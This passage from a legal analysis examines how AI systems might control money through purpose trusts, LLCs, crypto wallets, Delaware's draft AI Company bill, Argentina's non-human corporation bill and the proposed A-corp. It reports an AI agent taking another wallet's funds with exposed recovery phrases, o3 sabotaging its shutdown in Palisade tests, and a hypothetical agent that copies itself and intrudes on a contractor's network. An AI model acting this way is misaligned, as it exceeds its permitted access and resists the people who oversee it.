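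| Enforce the founder's limits | Nobody inside the company | Only the LLCs, which the software controls | Bank against the LLC, and enforcer against the bank |
| Receive what is left | Founder, unless the agreement excludes her | The other LLC and the founder, unless the agreement excludes her | Bank, for the trust's purpose, if the agreement excludes the founder |
| Close the company | Court or state | Software, court or state | Bank if the trust's terms allow, court or state |

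As sole member, the bank could rewrite the operating agreement, replace the software or take money out of the company, although it would have to use that money for the trust's purpose. Whether it may do any of this depends on the terms of the trust. If they let the bank step in when the software breaks its spending limit, a human institution can correct mistakes. If they forbid the bank to interfere at all, the bank owns the company in name only, and the enforcer's main job is to protect the software from the bank.

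LoPucki's worry about deterrence applies less here, because a regulator that cannot deter the software can still fine the bank or threaten its licence, if the law makes the bank responsible for what the LLC does. This arrangement might be harder to set up than it looks, because many banks would refuse to own a company they could not control, or would charge a lot for it.

The LLC could also outlast the enforcer's power. Where that power ends after 21 years, as in Minnesota, the software could go on spending the LLC's money afterward.

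Putting the money in an LLC would also weaken any limit on accumulation. The Accumulations Act 1800 restricted what trustees could do with income. Here the LLC earns the income, and if it reinvests everything, the bank receives nothing to accumulate. The $10 million could grow inside the company for centuries while the trust's only asset remained its membership in the LLC. A legislature that wanted to limit the fund would have to count what the company owns as well as what the trustee holds.

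## Crypto wallets and software that nobody owns

In every arrangement so far, a trustee or a company holds the money, and a court can give orders to either. Cryptocurrency makes it possible to leave both out. Bitcoin and similar currencies use a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, to record who can spend what. Spending from a wallet requires its private key, a very long secret number. The network checks that the key is right, but not whether the person or program using it can legally own anything.

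A founder could put the $10 million in a wallet and give the key to the AI system. The system would still legally own nothing, but if the founder kept no copy of the key, only the system could move the money in practice. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an agent with a wallet whose key no human ever held.

Control of a wallet can also pass to someone with no right to it. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model ran out of funds and used publicly exposed recovery phrases (lists of words that regenerate a wallet's key) to get into somebody else's wallet. The coins were play money on a test network, but real coins would have moved just as easily.

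### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Helm's *It’s AI! It’s Crypto—It’s Crypto Meets AI!* profiles the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Ayrey had left two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other, and they produced, among other things, a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. He then trained a smaller model on his own chats with Claude. According to Solana's *Slop World*, a coding mistake filled the training data with the remarks that had made Claude refuse, and the resulting model was crude, funny and obsessed with the meme.

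In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered the bot a grant. In its posts, the bot asked for a better processor, more training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, could not tell whether the money had gone to the bot or to Ayrey. Whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

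Much larger sums came from strangers. In October 2024 someone anonymously created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin, or cryptocurrency based on a joke, inspired by the bot's posts. The bot endorsed it, the price jumped, and people began sending tokens to the bot's wallet, some out of gratitude and some for publicity. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) counted 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet in mid-October, worth about $635,000. The wallet's total value soon appeared to pass $1 million when another memecoin, Fartcoin, surged, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*.

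A human controlled the wallet of Truth Terminal, the bot that people started calling the first AI millionaire. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reported that Ayrey said he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a "legal entity (trust or similar)". He also insisted that the bot wrote all its own posts. But he told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selected among branches of its output, so it was less independent than its admirers assumed.

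In late November 2024 Ayrey moved the funds to what he called a "globally distributed multisig address", according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*. A multisig wallet has several keys and needs more than one to approve a payment. This protects against theft, but it can obstruct a court. If a wallet needs three of five keys and the holders live in five countries, a judge who can compel only two of the holders cannot move the money.

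By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper. Vasileva notes in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that nobody could have sold them quickly without wrecking the projects behind them. More than half of the value came from a gift of one kind of token. Lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value.

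Ayrey's solution was a foundation to hold the wallets and the intellectual property, with a council of humans to act on the bot's behalf. He compared it to a guardianship or conservatorship, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). That month an anonymous buyer privately bought about 15 million Fartcoin, on condition of not dumping them on the market. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* adds that the foundation was a short-term measure and that the final goal was an autonomous entity.

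It is unclear whether Ayrey has got any closer to that goal, or what the holdings are worth now. The $43 million figure is a poor guide to their current value, since GOAT fell from about $0.84 in late November to $0.32 by January 23, and Roberts (2026) lists three other memecoins that had lost between 91% and 99% of their value by the start of 2026.

The most famous AI fortune therefore ended up with human custodians, and the risk of theft helps explain why. Someone in Australia hacked Ayrey during the craze. If a thief had emptied the bot's wallet before the foundation existed, Truth Terminal could not have sued. Ayrey could have, but presumably only by arguing that the money was his, which his tax lawyers wanted to avoid.

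### Legal shells for blockchain organisations

A few places offer a type of legal entity designed for money that software controls. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its money in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, and usually votes on spending with tokens. Without a legal entity, a DAO has trouble signing a lease or suing anyone, and a court may treat its members as partners who are personally liable for its debts.

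Wyoming's 2021 DAO law lets such a group register as an LLC and declare that an algorithm manages it. The DAO must have at least one member and a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers. As first enacted, the law allowed management by algorithm only if someone could update the smart contracts, and it dissolved a DAO that did nothing for a year. The Marshall Islands' 2022 DAO act also offers the LLC form, requires a registered agent in the islands, and makes people with large voting stakes identify themselves.

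These requirements ensure that somebody can be contacted, but they don't put a human in charge. An AI system cannot be a member in its own right, but the smart contract counts a vote from whoever holds the token's key, and a program can hold a key. A similar law in Tennessee requires at least one member to sign the founding papers. Since "person" elsewhere in Tennessee's code includes companies, one DAO could apparently form another.

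With a DAO LLC, the founder with $10 million would have a fund that could make contracts and sue thieves. But the LLC would also have a member, so she would again have to choose between a human owner, a purpose trust and the uncertain law on companies that have lost all their members.

### Cowen's tax dodge and Fagan's reply

Some people might prefer to have no legal shell. In a 2023 Bloomberg column, which Fagan discusses at length, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined AI agents that create other agents without any human telling them to. He suggested that nobody would own the new agents, which could take payments, rent their own servers and invest in their own improvement without paying tax. People would then have a reason to program an AI to serve them, renounce ownership of it and keep using its services tax-free. Human workers and AI systems with tax-paying owners would have to compete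 with these untaxed AIs. Cowen thought this would be a bad result.

Fagan agrees about the danger and gives the example of a program that prepares simple tax returns. If nobody knows who owns it, nobody pays tax on its profits, and it can undercut identical programs whose owners pay it. But Fagan says such software need not stay ownerless, because property law has had rules for finding owners since Roman times.

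Accession gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest on a fund belongs to the owner of the capital. Fagan applies this to a hypothetical company, Parent, Inc., which builds a program called Orphan AI to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to generate profit. Orphan finds some valuable gaps, doesn't report them, and sets up its own company, which uses them to sell medical software. (Fagan has to assume that the law has changed to allow such a company.) Under accession, Parent owns the new company and everything it earns.

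Fagan admits that the old cases do not settle this as neatly as his conclusion might suggest. The comparison with a newborn calf is imperfect because a calf needs its mother, while Orphan can run forever without Parent. The closest match is the rule for goods made from two people's inputs, which favours whoever supplied the more valuable part. Fagan thinks the more valuable part is Parent, because Orphan would not exist without it. But he also quotes David Hume, who thought that one part of a thing might count for more because its existence is "more separate and independent", which would favour Orphan.

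Fagan breaks the tie with an economic argument that Parent would spend less on building such programs if it could not keep what Orphan earned. He rejects splitting the profits for the same reason. This is persuasive for a company that builds software to make money, but less so for our founder, who wants to give the money away and would not be discouraged to learn that she can't keep it.

Accession resolves Cowen's problem when the maker is known. The tax authority could treat the AI's income as its maker's, even if she had announced that she renounced it. A legislature might need to provide for this expressly, because people can normally abandon their property. By the same reasoning, Ayrey probably owned Truth Terminal's tokens before the foundation took them, even though the donors thought they were giving the tokens to a bot.

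### Finders keepers

Software can also lose its connection to its maker. Fagan lists three ways this can happen: the maker loses track of it, as an owner might lose a pet without a tag; another AI creates it and leaves no identifying information; or the maker deliberately hides the link, perhaps by having the software pay its bills from an anonymous crypto wallet.

If the stray program sits on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would still apply accession and give it to the firm, much as the law often gives beavers and bees to the landowner. Most such programs would probably be on a commercial cloud. Fagan does not think Amazon should get the program merely because it rents out the machine, since Amazon doesn't control the code and has no particular reason to improve it. He would instead apply the rule of first possession, under which a wild animal on open land belongs to whoever catches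 it. For encrypted software, catching it would mean being the first to gain decrypted access.

Fagan wants the program to have a known owner who will pay its taxes and be liable for its accidents. The finder doesn't have to be good at running it, because a decryption specialist, for example, could sell it to someone who is. But the rule wastes some effort when several people try to claim the same program and only one succeeds.

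Capturing an ownerless AI program would sometimes cost more than the program is worth. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties in those cases, including for malicious programs that need to be shut down. He argues against declaring all ownerless AI to be government property, because the government would still have to catch a program before it could control it, and without rivals it would have little reason to act quickly.

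### Catching an encrypted wallet

Suppose the founder puts her $10 million into bitcoin, gives the AI system the only key to the wallet, hides every link to herself and dies. The system rents cloud servers and pays for them from the wallet. Fagan's rule would award it to the first person to gain access to it.

Guessing the key is hopeless, since there are around 10^77 possibilities. Someone hunting for the money would instead look for a forgotten backup, a bug in the software or a way to persuade the system to hand over its money. The last is plausible. According to Solana, Truth Terminal once promoted a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

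A bounty helps only if the hunter has a realistic chance of success. If an attempt costs $50,000 and has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, a $10 million wallet is worth only $10,000 to a hunter before costs. The bounty would have to be $40 million on top of the wallet for the attempt to break even. A government might pay that to stop a dangerous system, but paying it to collect tax on $10 million would be absurd.

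A larger bounty also would not fix the problem that keys and programs can be copied. Fagan likes decrypted access as a test because a person either controls the code or doesn't, which makes it easy to verify. But a hunter who copies the key shares access with the AI system, which can still empty the wallet a second later. A better test would be who first moves the coins to a new wallet, because the blockchain records that publicly.

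The blockchain doesn't record whether a wallet is ownerless, however. An address has no name on it, and a wallet untouched for ten years may belong to a long-term saver. If the law rewarded the first person to break in, every thief could claim to have thought that the wallet belonged to an ownerless AI. American law currently makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. Fagan acknowledges this in a footnote and says that legislatures could change the law to permit capture. Such a change would need safeguards. Some rules on found property make the finder notify the authorities and wait for the owner to come forward, and a similar rule could make anyone who captures coins deposit them with a court for a year.

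The benefit to society of capturing money is also doubtful. Fagan's case for first possession is that useful things are wasted when they lie idle, which applies well to land or to a good program. Bitcoin that nobody can spend isn't waste in the same sense, because it doesn't leave a productive resource unused. The stronger reasons to want the wallet are to pay people whom the system has harmed and to collect unpaid tax.

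A government would usually do better to target the companies that the system depends on. It could order the cloud provider to stop hosting the system, or exchanges not to turn its coins into dollars. This might stop the spending without recovering anything. If the only copy of the key disappeared along with the program, the $10 million would stay on the ledger, out of reach of victims, tax collectors and the founder's heirs. Similarly, a law could cap what AI systems may hold and declare everything above the cap forfeit, but officials would still need the key to collect it.

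The cryptography that protects a wallet may eventually be broken, though. *Elon Musk Says Bitcoin Is Safe as He Pursues His 'Reverse Cramer'* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 three American security agencies said recent AI discoveries affect some of the cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat. If bitcoin's own signatures became breakable, a system that was still running could move its coins to a safer kind of wallet, if one existed. If the system had shut down, its coins would stay where they were, and the first person to break the old signatures could take them whether or not any legislature had adopted Fagan's rule.

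## The Delaware and Argentine bills for companies run by AI

In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed new kinds of company for AI systems to run. A founder can already try this with an ordinary LLC, but only by relying on an untested reading of laws written with human owners in mind. The two proposals would specify who owns such a company and who is responsible for it. Both also depend on people more than their supporters' publicity suggests.

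The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a legal person with a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as manager. The bill defines an AI agent as software that makes decisions toward preset goals "without routine human supervision or intervention".

To register an AIC, a business would first have to apply to a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which officials let a few businesses try something new without having to follow particular rules. A committee with ten voting members would decide on each application, normally within 30 days, and applicants could not appeal. The members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice.

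The committee might not approve the founder with $10 million. Only entities can apply, so she would need to form a company first, even though the draft elsewhere allows an individual to be a member. The application must explain how the project would benefit the public. An AIC could test its business only on other entities, because the definition of a "counterparty" leaves out individuals. The committee might well approve a company whose AI system ran an archive and sold access to libraries, but probably not one that only paid the system's hosting bill.

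These restrictions come from the sandbox chapter. A separate chapter sets out the rules for AICs, which may have any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not they seek a profit. Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move that chapter into the state's ordinary law if the tests go well, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. The rules for AICs could therefore long outlast the sandbox.

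### The member's powers over the AI manager

An AIC's manager is an AI agent that runs the business and must keep a signed record of everything it does. The draft counts the agent as a "person" only in passages about the manager, and the agent owns nothing. The member can retrain the agent, change the company's stated purpose and, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, close the company at any time. If an AIC loses its manager, the member must run the company and choose a new AI agent within 30 days.

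The member also controls the company's lawsuits, because under section 81-702 "only the member" may start a case in the company's name to enforce its rights. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal writer, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, but if a cloud provider took an AIC's money and delivered nothing, the AI manager could not sue unless the member agreed.

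Section 81-702 also weakens one of the draft's safeguards. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which is unusual for a company's sole owner. But if only the member can sue for the company, it is hard to see who would enforce those duties against the member, except perhaps a court-appointed receiver or a later owner.

### Capital, payouts and liability

Every AIC must have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or very safe short-term securities. There is no limit on how much capital an AIC could hold.

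Either the member or the AI agent can decide to pay money out to the member, as long as the AIC still has adequate capital afterward. If the minimum were $1 million, and the AIC had no debts and needed very little money for its business, the founder's company could put in $10 million and take almost $9 million back the next day. A member who knowingly took too much would have to return the excess.

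No clause requires an AIC to pay anything out, so it could reinvest all its income. A founder could probably also give up the right to payouts before the AIC closes, because that right is not on the draft's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. She apparently could not give up the money left at closing, because the AIC must pay its debts and hand the remainder to the member, and the agreement cannot change the winding-up rules. So every AIC would have a residual claimant, unlike some of the LLCs that Bayern describes.

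The member's own creditors could also reach the fund. They could ask a court to redirect the AIC's payouts to them and, if the payouts took too long to cover the debt, to sell the member's interest to another eligible owner. If the member went bankrupt, the AIC would dissolve.

The rules on harm have attracted the most criticism. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the member's protection from liability looked too generous and lacked a developed justification. An AIC's debts are its own, and an injured person could not sue the member just because the AIC was acting as the member's agent or tool, if the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The member would be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law, and for allowing business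 that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's purpose. The draft's definition of "wilful" favours victims because it covers anyone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

The rule on capital could make the member's protection much weaker than it looks. A member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC has $10 million, its minimum capital is $1 million, and it loses a lawsuit for $14 million. It now needs assets of more than $15 million. Read literally, the draft requires the member to pay in another $5 million or so, and the injured person can sue for it. An owner of an ordinary LLC would normally lose only the $10 million already in the company. Another clause shields the member from covering the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise",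 so a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

Even on the stricter reading, the duty is worth only as much as the member can pay. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the draft does not require it to keep adequate capital afterward. A rich founder could own the AIC through an LLC with few other assets. The committee could, and probably should, close this gap by attaching conditions when it approves an application.

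The draft also deals with LoPucki's worry that nobody can prove criminal or harmful intent when software acts. It presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know anything the agent could work out from its training, which is quite harsh when that training covers most of the internet.

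Delaware would treat an AIC as a partnership for state tax, even though it has only one owner. Partners generally report a partnership's income on their own tax returns, so the AIC's owner would owe the tax, and Cowen's untaxed AI agents could not exist as AICs.

### Perpetual duration under a three-year law

Section 81-203 gives an AIC "perpetual duration", subject to any limits in other state law. The law that creates AICs would last only three years. The draft sets these deadlines:

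- The programme starts no later than six months after the bill becomes law.
- Each participant must finish its test within 24 months of receiving a registration number.
- The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts.
- The whole Act expires 36 months after it becomes law, unless the legislature extends it.

Participants must explain in advance how they will wind down their tests. But the draft has no rule for an AIC that still exists when the Act expires, so "perpetual" matters mainly if Delaware makes the AIC permanent. The legislature might have to decide this without the evidence the sandbox is supposed to produce, because interim reports are optional and the committee's final report is due six months after the last test ends, which could be several months after the Act expires.

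Even if AICs became permanent, one owned by an individual would end when that person died, unless they had already transferred it. Death ends a person's membership, and an AIC with no member dissolves. Delaware's ordinary LLC law allows 90 days to find a replacement, but the AIC chapter allows no time. A founder therefore could not leave an AIC to her daughter as a running business. The daughter would presumably inherit the surplus, although the draft provides only for payment to "the member", and by then there would be none. A company that owned an AIC could keep it going for as long as the company lasted.

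Section 81-901 would let the legislature change or repeal the rules at any time, for existing AICs as well as new ones. A future legislature could therefore limit how long AICs last, or how much they own, even for companies that had already grown large. By contrast, the Accumulations Act that Parliament passed in 1800 did not apply to Thellusson's own will.

### Bayern's two routes, and who owns the owner

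In Bayern's method, the founder rewrites the operating agreement so that the LLC does not dissolve when it has no members, and then leaves. This would not work with an AIC, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member and section 81-205 prevents the operating agreement from changing that. The AIC would continue only to sell its assets and pay its debts.

His fallback, in which two companies own each other, also fails. Section 81-201 bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, and each AIC can have only one member.

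The Delaware draft prohibits AICs from owning each other or having no members, but a founder might get around both rules with an ordinary LLC. An AIC's member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own that corporation or LLC. The founder could make an LLC the member of the AIC and then make the AIC the LLC's only member. The two would own each other, and section 81-201 would not apply because only one of them is an AIC. She could also try to leave the LLC with no members, though it is uncertain whether LLC law allows this.

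The state might not notice the change. A founder could enter the sandbox as the human owner of an LLC and give the LLC away later. The AIC's member would stay the same, so nobody would have to amend the AIC's certificate. The draft calls for each member to name a human representative, but that person need not own anything or be able to pay for any harm. An official who found out could order the AIC to dissolve if the arrangement was "contrary to public policy". It would be simpler to require every chain of ownership to end with human owners.

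A purpose trust could not itself be a member. The sandbox chapter counts trusts as entities, but applicants must also qualify as members, and the only trusts that qualify are statutory trusts. These are business entities that people form by filing a certificate with the state, unlike purpose trusts under section 3556, which need no filing.

The trustee of a purpose trust might still qualify, because the trustee legally owns the property. A trust company that is a Delaware corporation is on the list of permitted members, and the draft does not bar a member from holding its interest for somebody or something else. A cautious trustee would still put an LLC between itself and the AI-run company, so that the duty to keep adding capital fell on the LLC.

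So the founder could create a purpose trust for her AI system's upkeep, have the trustee own an LLC, and have the LLC own an AIC. The AI system would manage the $10 million under a statute written for companies run by AI. The LLC would receive any surplus, and the trustee would hold it for the trust's purpose. If Delaware made AICs permanent, the arrangement would need no human owner or beneficiary and would have no end date.

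She might not want the AIC, because a purpose trust that owns an ordinary LLC can do nearly the same thing today, without a minimum capital rule or a duty to keep adding money. The AIC's advantage is certainty, since a court could hardly object to an AI agent managing the company when the statute requires it.

### The argument over the AIC in Delaware

Zeberkiewicz works at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work, leads a public-private partnership developing the plan for involving industry. Its chief executive, John Nay, and the Secretary of State made the case for AICs in Fortune. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail, so the law should give these businesses a recognisable legal identity. Anyone harmed would then have a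 definite entity to sue. They expect that without such a law, the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

That argument works for honest businesses that want legal certainty. It is weaker for people who would choose anonymous infrastructure, because the AIC is voluntary and requires a named owner, capital and records. Someone who has hidden a wallet key inside a program to avoid having an owner gains nothing by forming an AIC.

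Businesses are already experimenting with AI agents without the new law. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna decides stock and prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the Delaware draft, said Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. He complained that it was unclear who is responsible for such agents when something goes wrong.

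Supporters are vaguer about what AICs would do. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a risky business such as a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do that in the real world. Neither Callahan nor another committee member could predict which regulations applicants would ask to avoid.

Money is part of the Delaware bill's appeal. Taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so Delaware would need about 20,000 of them to increase its income from companies by even 1%. LoPucki predicted that states would be reluctant to restrict companies they profit from. Under the Delaware bill, the Secretary of State would chair the committee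 that admits AICs, appoint two of its voting members and set the minimum capital, which seems like too much power for one office with an interest in the fees.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check how the programme was going because, as Quinn points out, many of the records participants submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The draft does require an AIC to tell counterparties that it is part of a temporary test and where they can complain.

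In April the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that tracks an ordinary currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project. On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

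As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027. Because the bill creates a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's government promised more when President Javier Milei promoted "non-human corporations" in an article for the Financial Times. According to Stanciuc, AI agents or robots would run these companies, which could sign contracts, hold assets and operate without human shareholders. The business newspaper El Cronista reports that Argentine law does not currently provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons that humans represent.

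Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on May 29, 2026. It would replace a 1972 companies law (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Most of the attention went to two new kinds of company. One is the automated company, which would operate through algorithms or AI agents. The other is for DAOs, the token-governed groups that Wyoming already lets register as LLCs.

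The Argentine bill's articles on DAOs require human involvement at several points. Article 260 requires human administrators, whose appointments go into a public register. A promoter must sign the founding document and take charge of setting the company up. The software must also ensure that only members who have passed an identity check can buy or transfer tokens. A program can apparently vote in a Wyoming DAO just by holding a token's key, but in Argentina it would first have to get through the identity check, perhaps by way of a company that held the tokens for it.

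The promoter has unlimited liability only for the company's obligations at formation, and only until the company has properly registered and takes them over. After that, anyone the software harms can claim against the company's assets, but can claim against an administrator only for the administrator's own misconduct, such as deliberate harm, abuse of power or a breach of the law or the company's rules. If the company has almost no assets and the administrator did nothing wrong, the victim may get nothing. Delaware's draft would at least give the victim an argument for making the owner put more money into the company.

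A DAO company would have no fixed lifespan. Under Article 265, it would dissolve if its main program could never run again, if the members permanently lost access to the program through no fault of their own, or if someone changed the program so that it no longer identified members properly. The token holders would presumably share any remaining assets, since they are the owners.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on June 24. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that the minister saw no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others. This is hard to assess because hardly any such companies exist. The objections that Muñoz lists were mostly about other issues: liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs. The legal newspaper Diario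 Judicial, in *Noticias del día* (2026), acknowledged the international controversy over the bill but considered the most delicate legal point to be how to establish intention, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators.

The bill then stalled, and the government's senators revived the committee debate in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Within ten days, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that the text would change so that every automated company had somebody responsible for it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that this ruled out a company with no human participation.

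That conclusion may be too strong. Bullrich said "physical" persons would be responsible, but also that the managing body would need at least one *legal* person competent to control the automated systems. A company would qualify as a legal person. Unless the new wording also requires a human being behind that company, one company could be responsible for another, and neither would need a human owner. Delaware's draft has the same gap.

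A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, is titled *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* ("Regime of Corporate Modernisation, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility"). It would modernise the 1972 law and covers automated companies, DAOs and the identification of companies' real owners. The government's bill was still in the Senate committee on August 20 and had not become law by late September.

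### The two proposals compared

The table compares an AIC with Argentina's DAO company because the rules for automated companies are the part of the Argentine bill that the government has promised to rewrite.

| Question | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's DAO company |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the assets? | An AI manager, which the member can retrain | Software and token holders, with human administrators |
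| Who can enforce the limits? | The member, state officials and creditors, who can ask a court to dissolve it | Token holders and regulators |
| Who receives what is left? | The member | Presumably the token holders |
| When must it end? | When it has no member, or when the member or a court closes it | When its main program fails for good, the members lose access to it, or it stops identifying them |

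The proposals treat the loss of an AI system differently. In Delaware, if an AIC's manager stops working, the member can appoint another, and a court may dissolve the company if it goes 30 days without one. In Argentina, a DAO company whose program was permanently lost would have to close. Argentina's rule is a better fit for a fund that exists to keep one AI system running, because it releases the money once there is nothing left to maintain. Delaware's rule would let the $10 million pass from one AI manager to the next for as long as the AIC had an owner.

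Neither proposal limits how much a company may hold, but Argentina's would make a large holding easier to see. A DAO company could keep digital books only if the public could verify them and reconstruct the company's assets at any later date. Regulators could demand information about its technology, but would need a court order for trade secrets. Under the Delaware bill, the member of an AIC could inspect all its records, but the public could see little beyond the company's name, member, registered agent and stated purpose.

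## The algorithmic corporation and the dispute over AI property

Delaware's draft bill assumes that a company's AI manager is one identifiable agent. That may be hard to establish, because AI systems can copy themselves, divide a task among several systems and vanish within minutes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to deal with this difficulty. Humans would own the A-corp and AIs would run it, and it would hold money and computing power in its own name.

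Two of the three, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had argued earlier that AIs that owned property would be less likely to attack people. Others fear that AI property would cause people to lose their power even without an attack.

### Which AI did it

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends some cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the householder that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the other systems deny responsibility.

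"Thin" identity connects each AI action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the AI that misbehaved. Thin identity is not enough, because an owner cannot watch everything a capable agent does and often could not have prevented the harm. Even then, a fine might deter the AI if it needs the money for its goals.

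An A-corp would solve the thin problem by having identifiable humans as owners. They would have to identify themselves when forming it, and a sale would take effect only once publicly recorded. This is stricter than Delaware's draft, which lets someone own the entity through an LLC. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud.

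The owner would give an AI manager a private key for signing everything the A-corp does. The manager could issue weaker keys to other AIs, letting one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. Before paying, a bank would check the signature and the permission against a public registry. The A-corp would be responsible for anything signed with its key, even if the AI that signed had ignored its instructions. The key is much like a crypto wallet's key, but the registry links it to a named person. Arbel and colleagues see no need for a blockchain, since blockchains help people stay anonymous.

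An A-corp needs its own property partly because an owner would not want to give an AI agent access to her whole bank account. The property also lets injured people collect compensation and gives the AIs something to lose. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make AIs use A-corps for significant public dealings and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered AIs. Without that requirement, an AI with a hidden wallet could stay outside the system.

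### How control of resources is meant to sort AIs

The proposed solution to the thick problem starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI cannot run without computing power, whatever its goal. In an A-corp, whoever holds the master key controls the money that buys computing power, so they have a strong reason to share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals.

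Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The first holds the master key and might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. If it mistakenly gave the second full control, the second could spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, and the first would have no legal remedy because the law would not recognise any AI outside the A-corp.

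Competition is supposed to eliminate A-corps that make such mistakes. An A-corp whose AIs work against each other wastes money, runs out of computing power and fails. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the law can deter such A-corps with fines.

Nobody has yet run an A-corp, so this is conjecture based on an analogy with human firms. The analogy is partly reasonable, since founders choose partners carefully and badly run firms fail. But a rich firm can survive a lot of bad management. An A-corp with $10 million in savings and a $300,000 hosting bill could last for decades even if its AIs cooperated badly. Competition would also favour A-corps that keep their resources, whether or not anyone wanted them to grow.

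Some evidence suggests that AIs' behaviour depends on what they treat as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. These results suggest that the existence of copies affects how some models behave, but they don't show that an AI would come to identify with a company because the company pays for its computing.

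### Who receives an A-corp's surplus

If the founder put her $10 million into an A-corp, she would be the residual claimant. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner might not want AIs spending the A-corp's assets on their own goals. She could take everything out as dividends and close the company. If the A-corp was doing well, she might prefer to pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they liked.

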